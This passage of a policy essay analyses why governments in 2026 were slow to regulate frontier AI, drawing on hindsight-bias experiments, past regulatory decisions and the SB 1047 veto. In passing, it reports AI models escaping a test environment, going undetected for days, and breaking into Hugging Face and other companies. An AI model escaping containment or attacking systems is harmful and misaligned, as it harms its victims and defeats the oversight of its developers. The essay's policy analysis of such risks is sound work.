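The dates in the table fit several explanations. One is that security agencies drove the American response and the public warnings mattered less. Mythos could do something those agencies already understood and feared, and the government responded with measures familiar to them, early access to models and export controls. Governments have been slower to act on warnings about other harms. Strait told the Dublin conference that harm to children from social media was hard to prove, and that governments acted only after whistleblowers and internal studies supplied the evidence. This explanation fits the June response well but is weaker for the months after July, when the evidence about hacking was stronger and Washington's main step was a pledge.

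The midterm election explains some of the later changes better than either warning does. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, 16 days after the Democrats won Congress, Trahan published a version that would let stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The breach had not worsened in the meantime. But the election can't explain the bill itself, whose sponsors published a draft in June, or the ten-member letter, which also came before the vote.

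The change lost the bill the support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the first version with Trahan and has not signed on to the new one. Democrats still need some Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and of the three leading bills only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

Lobbying is a harder explanation to test, because a bill that companies weakened looks much like one that its sponsors wrote cautiously. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes Congress as "heavily lobbied by Big Tech". The draft that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could request this, and a federal judge would decide. The draft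 would also override some state laws.

The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, interprets the October draft as a sign that Anthropic fears government action against itself more than too little regulation. Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. Those two powers are also the easiest for a president with a grudge to misuse, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after the June suspension. Involving a judge could therefore be a proper safeguard as well as an obstacle. In November the company's chief executive proposed stronger rules, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) criticised as too weak, so the October draft is a poor guide to where companies will end up.

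Industry lobbying clearly failed in some places, including Connecticut. Ordinary procedure may have delayed federal rules as much as lobbying did. The June House draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight committees, and the House then spent most of the autumn away campaigning.

The last explanation, which Trump has given, is that governments did not need new rules because they already had enough power. The June suspension supports this, since officials halted two leading models without a new law. But they used a power designed for exports, which gave companies no test to prepare for and no public standard for lifting the suspension. Officials also did not halt OpenAI's models after a breach that had a real victim. Existing powers help only if officials are willing to use them, as Gerding argued about financial regulators.

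The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, supports consequences for AI attacks and compulsory public reporting of them, but is ambivalent about letting Homeland Security shut models down, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026). Lorica, who by default would apply existing laws to each industry, also supports requiring laboratories to report serious incidents with internal models. Courts can make a developer pay for damage only if the victim can find out who caused it, and ordinary liability law does not require a company to disclose that its own test has escaped.

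## How hindsight shapes judgements of regulatory timing

Voters, historians and official inquiries will judge whether governments moved too slowly in 2026, and they will know how things turned out. Suppose the minister lets the company release the model in the official's file. A delay would have averted only a tenth of the harm, so the threshold for acting was 25 percent, and the official had estimated the danger at 17 percent. The release was a reasonable choice, but six months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital.

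Some members of the inquiry may doubt that 17 percent was ever an honest estimate, because an attack now looks like the obvious result of releasing a model that could break into networks. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once we know it. Other members may accept the estimate but still condemn the minister because patients died. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew.

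If the minister instead delays the release by 60 days, hospitals repair their systems and the criminals find no way in, the public sees a company that lost two months of sales over an attack that never came. Nobody has reasoned badly, but the evidence in the minister's favour is the absence of an attack, and governments rarely hold inquiries into events that did not happen.

### What the experiments found

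The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Israeli students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings for each. Fischhoff told one group no ending and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four was true. All the students then used the passage to estimate how likely each ending had been. Students who were told the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 percent, compared with 34 percent among students who were told no ending. Across 24 such comparisons, students always rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

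Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess how people who did not know the ending had answered, which is what an inquiry has to do.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won. An inquiry into an AI disaster could easily treat test results the same way. In the earlier example, 190 of 230 alarming results were false alarms, but after a disaster people would remember the one alarm that came before it.

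Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures in 2024 and 2025. Since researchers have found the bias in many other settings, from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, the failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

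Hindsight can also change who gets the blame. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris might get caught under the bridge and flood the riverbank unless the city paid an operator to raise it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so the students were to favour hiring the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent, which is the threshold C/(rH) with r equal to 1.

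Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, and 24 percent of them would have hired the bridge operator. The others heard it as a trial after a flood, and 57 percent of them held the city responsible for not hiring one. A judge's warning about hindsight made no difference. The testimony suggested that the city had been right, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. The students did not deliberate as a jury would, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame, so the real gap could be smaller.

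Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated the second effect by telling people the odds. In one of their cases, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably add five years to his life, but kills 8 percent of patients. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 to 3, and the average was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers questioned afterwards said that the outcome should not count, yet it had affected their ratings too.

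Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, showing each person only one version of the story. The effect was larger than in the original, and it appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to a regulator's position. A man chooses a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. A minister who holds back a model has also turned down a gamble, but nobody can say how it would have gone, so the company can insist that the release would have turned out well.

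Election results suggest that voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Where the government raised relief spending from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection, gained it no votes. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

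Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters cannot see how bad a flood would have been without preparation, but they did not test this directly. They also found that voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals, so gratitude for a cheque may partly explain why they did not reward preparation. Either explanation is discouraging for a minister who delays a model's release while hospitals repair their systems, because the benefit is invisible and goes to no particular person.

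### What regulators knew in past booms

People see several famous decisions differently because they know a crash came later. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, published a list of questions about over-the-counter derivatives. These are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. She proposed no rules. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Arthur Levitt, objected publicly the same day. They worried that her questions would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That October Congress temporarily froze the commission's power to write rules on these derivatives, and in 2000 it removed most of them from the commission's authority.

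The insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of derivatives that paid out on defaults, and in the 2008 crisis it needed a government rescue of up to $182 billion. Many people now think of Born as the regulator who foresaw the crisis. She could not have foreseen AIG's collapse in any detail, because that type of derivative was a tiny part of the market in 1998. No one can show that her rules would have stopped the mortgage lending behind the crisis, either.

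The decision to stop Born looks poor even without the hindsight of the 2008 financial crisis. Asking questions was a small step that needed little evidence to justify it, and Congress could have protected existing contracts by law. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion to save it. Congress imposed its freeze a month later, even though the near-collapse had strengthened the evidence for Born's concern.

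Greenspan's reputation has changed in a more complicated way. In a speech in December 1996, he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 index of large American companies, then at about 744, doubled by March 2000 and then lost half its value. Many people now remember the speech as a warning that he failed to act on. But even at its low of about 777 in October 2002, the index was above its level on the day of the speech. The Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, did fall below its 1996 level. If Greenspan had burst the bubble in 1996, he might also have prevented some of the growth that cut American unemployment from 5.4 percent that year to 4 percent in 2000.

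In August 2002 Greenspan defended his inaction by arguing that a central bank can't be sure a bubble exists until it bursts, and that only an interest rate increase large enough to damage the economy would have stopped this one. The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years, so readers can compare his defence with what he said at the time. In September 1996 he told colleagues that there was a stock market bubble problem. He also said that tighter limits on borrowing to buy shares would end it, but that he did not know what else they would do.

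The transcript weakens his claim that he could not have recognised the bubble, but supports his claim that he was worried about side effects. By 2002 he also doubted that limits on borrowing would have worked. The evidence in between may have changed his mind, or he may have misremembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. Fischhoff describes a study that found this kind of memory error. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated how likely various outcomes were. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

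In 1865 Britain's "red flag" law limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was regulating steam engines that weighed many tons and frightened horses, at a time when horses pulled nearly all the traffic. The law is now a standard example of foolish regulation, and people often say that it strangled the car industry, even though the petrol car was still 20 years away when it passed.

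A fairer complaint is that Parliament took too long to change the law. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for a flag but still required someone to walk in front of the vehicle. It did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, when French and German companies were already selling cars. Critics who blame the law for lost car sales should also consider the deaths it may have prevented. About 7,300 people died on British roads in 1930, yet hardly anyone now says Parliament acted too quickly in 1896.

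Many politicians say governments waited too long to regulate social media, and some cite this as a reason to regulate AI early. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025. But researchers still disagree about how much the platforms harm teenagers. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Others reply that such averages can hide serious harm to some girls. An official who proposed a ban in 2012 would have had very little evidence for it.

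That official could still have required platforms to share their own research. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal studies in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Under such a rule, regulators could have read these studies as soon as the company finished them. Governments therefore deserve more criticism for not collecting evidence than for not acting without it.

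### The veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down fully, as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reports. The largest developers would also have faced mandatory outside safety audits and clearer legal liability for harm.

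Before Newsom vetoed the bill, more than 100 employees of AI companies had urged him on 9 September to sign it, warning that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to get and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*. Anthropic told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it and wanted national rules instead, according to SF Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). One of the bill's sponsors called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a press release from the California State Senate.

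Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave several reasons for his decision. The table compares them with later events.

| Newsom's reason in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. | Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and some of them set new records. |
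| The bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. | The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and one of them was an unreleased prototype. |
| Rules should rest on evidence about how AI's abilities are developing. | Evaluators have gathered much more of this evidence, and models have attacked real companies. |
| A federal institute was already working on guidance. | Federal testing was still voluntary in December 2026. |

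His first objection has held up well, but his second has held up badly, because a rule based on how people used a model would have missed an attack that began in a laboratory. He could not have known in 2024 how either would turn out.

Newsom did not say how likely he thought a disaster was. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he and the bill's supporters disagreed mainly about how well it would work and what it would cost. Suppose two governors in 2024 both put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent, and that the bill would cost 10 units and a disaster would cause 400 units of harm. The first governor thinks the bill would avert half the harm, which makes it worth its cost if the chance of a disaster is above 5 percent, and signs it. The second thinks it would cover the wrong models and avert only a tenth of the harm, which raises that threshold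 to 25 percent, and vetoes it. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to raise the 10 percent estimate, and the training figures for the Claude models are a reason to expect less from the bill.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for days, and a company cannot shut down a model it does not know has escaped. An outside auditor might have found the weakness in the test environment beforehand, but OpenAI's models may not have met the bill's threshold.

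Newsom has since changed his position. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that centres on disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that legislators dropped compulsory outside audits from that law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, predicted in February 2026 that audits might return under the next governor. Newsom revived the idea himself that September, after the break-ins, when he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a "change of tune". Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up voluntary independent safety assessments.

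In November, a panel of four experts recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and have the power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wanted companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and suggested that officials rather than companies might choose the auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Some of these proposals go further than SB 1047.

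This need not be an admission by Newsom that the veto was a mistake. An official who puts a danger at 10 percent may be right to veto a bill. If he then sees models attack real companies and raises his estimate to 40 percent, he may also be right to want a stronger bill. The later events alone do not show that the veto was wrong when he made it.

A better criticism uses only what Newsom knew in September 2024. If the size threshold was the main problem, he could have asked for a different one before the bill reached him. Wiener complained on the day of the veto that the governor had offered no such input. Newsom had no comparable bill ready, only narrower measures such as a law expanding the state's work on AI threats to critical infrastructure, which Governor of California (2024) announced the same day. SB 53 took effect 15 months later, without the audits or the shutdown requirement. In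 defence of the veto, a law aimed at the wrong models might have been hard to replace, and the federal government had just agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Rejecting this version of the bill was defensible, but leaving the state with no binding safety duties for frontier developers while legislators wrote another was harder to justify.

### A rule adopted a month before a crash

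A market crash can distort how people judge a rule that did not cause it. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, when Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Suppose Congress had adopted a strict licensing law on 5 October and everything else had been the same. Investors would still have worried about how companies would finance their data centres and whether the spending would pay off. The Nasdaq would still have fallen, but most commentators would probably have blamed the law.

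In a real case, nobody can be sure whether a crash would have happened without the rule. Suppose that during a boom there is a 6 percent chance of a crash in any given month, and that a strict rule raises it to 8 percent. If a crash follows within the month, there is a 25 percent chance (2 in 8) that it would not have happened without the rule.

All three effects would then count against the rule. People would say anyone could have predicted the crash, and they would judge the law by the money they lost. If the licensing process had stopped a model that would have attacked a bank, nobody would know. Legislators elsewhere would see a law followed by a crash and might drop their own bills. Without the law, critics could use the same crash to argue regulators had let a bubble grow too long.

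A better estimate would use the change in share prices on the day investors learned that the law would pass, because investors would have reacted to most of its expected cost then. It could also compare companies that needed a licence with AI companies that did not. If share prices in both groups fell equally in November, the law probably wasn't the main cause. Even if the law did cause the crash, that would be evidence only about the cost of tightening, and the harm the law prevented might still have been greater.

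### A procedure for fair judgement

Most disputes about timing are hard to settle because nobody wrote down the odds. A fairer procedure would begin before the decision:

1. Officials record their estimate of the probability that the danger is real, the cost of tightening, the size of the harm and the share of it that the measure would avert, with the evidence for each. They date the record and give it to an auditor.
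2. A later reviewer checks whether the probability was above the bar for acting. The reviewer also asks whether a careful official could have reached those figures from the evidence available then, including any that the official could easily have obtained.
3. Reviewers judge a regulator on many decisions together, and check whether dangers rated at 17 percent turned out to be real about 17 percent of the time.

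The record for the model in the official's file would show a 17 percent probability that the danger was real, above the 5 percent bar for delay. Delay would be the right decision whether or not the danger was later confirmed.

The third step matters because a regulator that acts on a 17 percent chance of danger will be wrong 83 times in 100. Suppose a regulator delays 12 models, each with an estimated 17 percent chance of being dangerous, and none turns out to be. Critics would call this proof of overreaction, but it would happen 11 percent of the time even if every estimate was correct. If none of 30 delayed models turned out to be dangerous, the critics would have a good case, because correct estimates would produce that result only 0.4 percent of the time. Testers would have to keep studying delayed models in isolation to learn whether the delays had been necessary.

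Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, so reviewers also need procedures that limit it. An auditor could give them a mixed batch of old files with the outcomes removed. That would not work for a famous disaster, but Kamin and Rachlinski point to studies that reduced the bias by having people write down reasons why things might have gone differently. A review panel could do this before it discusses the decision.

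Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome is evidence about the decision that led to it. Suppose one adviser put the chance of a break-in at 10 percent, another put it at 50 percent, and a reviewer trusted them equally. If the break-in happens, the reviewer should be 83 percent confident in the second adviser's estimate. That is a good reason to listen to the second adviser next time, but it does not show that the first was careless, because one event can't settle whether an estimate was reasonable.

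Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are fair evidence of a decision's quality when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. After an accident, a company that kept no record of its estimates, or refuses to show it, therefore deserves less benefit of the doubt than one that shares its records.

Under this procedure, officials who know that a reviewer will read their figures may choose numbers that are easy to defend. An official who wants to approve a release could estimate the danger at 4 percent when the threshold is 5. A separate estimate by someone outside the decision would help, though both estimates may rely on the same company's tests. The size of the harm and the burden of tightening also depend partly on values, so reviewers can check whether a decision followed from the figures more easily than whether the figures were right.

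Pooling decisions works best for dangers that show up often, such as a model's ability to break into networks, and helps much less with rare catastrophes. Fischhoff asks who could disprove a claim that there was a 7 percent chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. A careless regulator could go decades without a disaster, while a careful one could have one in its first year. For such dangers, reviewers can look at near misses and at how officials handled the evidence, but the record will never be long enough to check the probabilities.

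Publishing an estimate of 17 percent immediately could also move the share price of a company that had done nothing wrong. One solution is to delay publication, as the Federal Reserve does for five years with its meeting transcripts. But the economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage found that Fed officials became less willing to voice dissent in meetings after they learned in 1993 that the transcripts would become public. A regulator might get more honest figures by collecting each official's estimate separately, before they meet.
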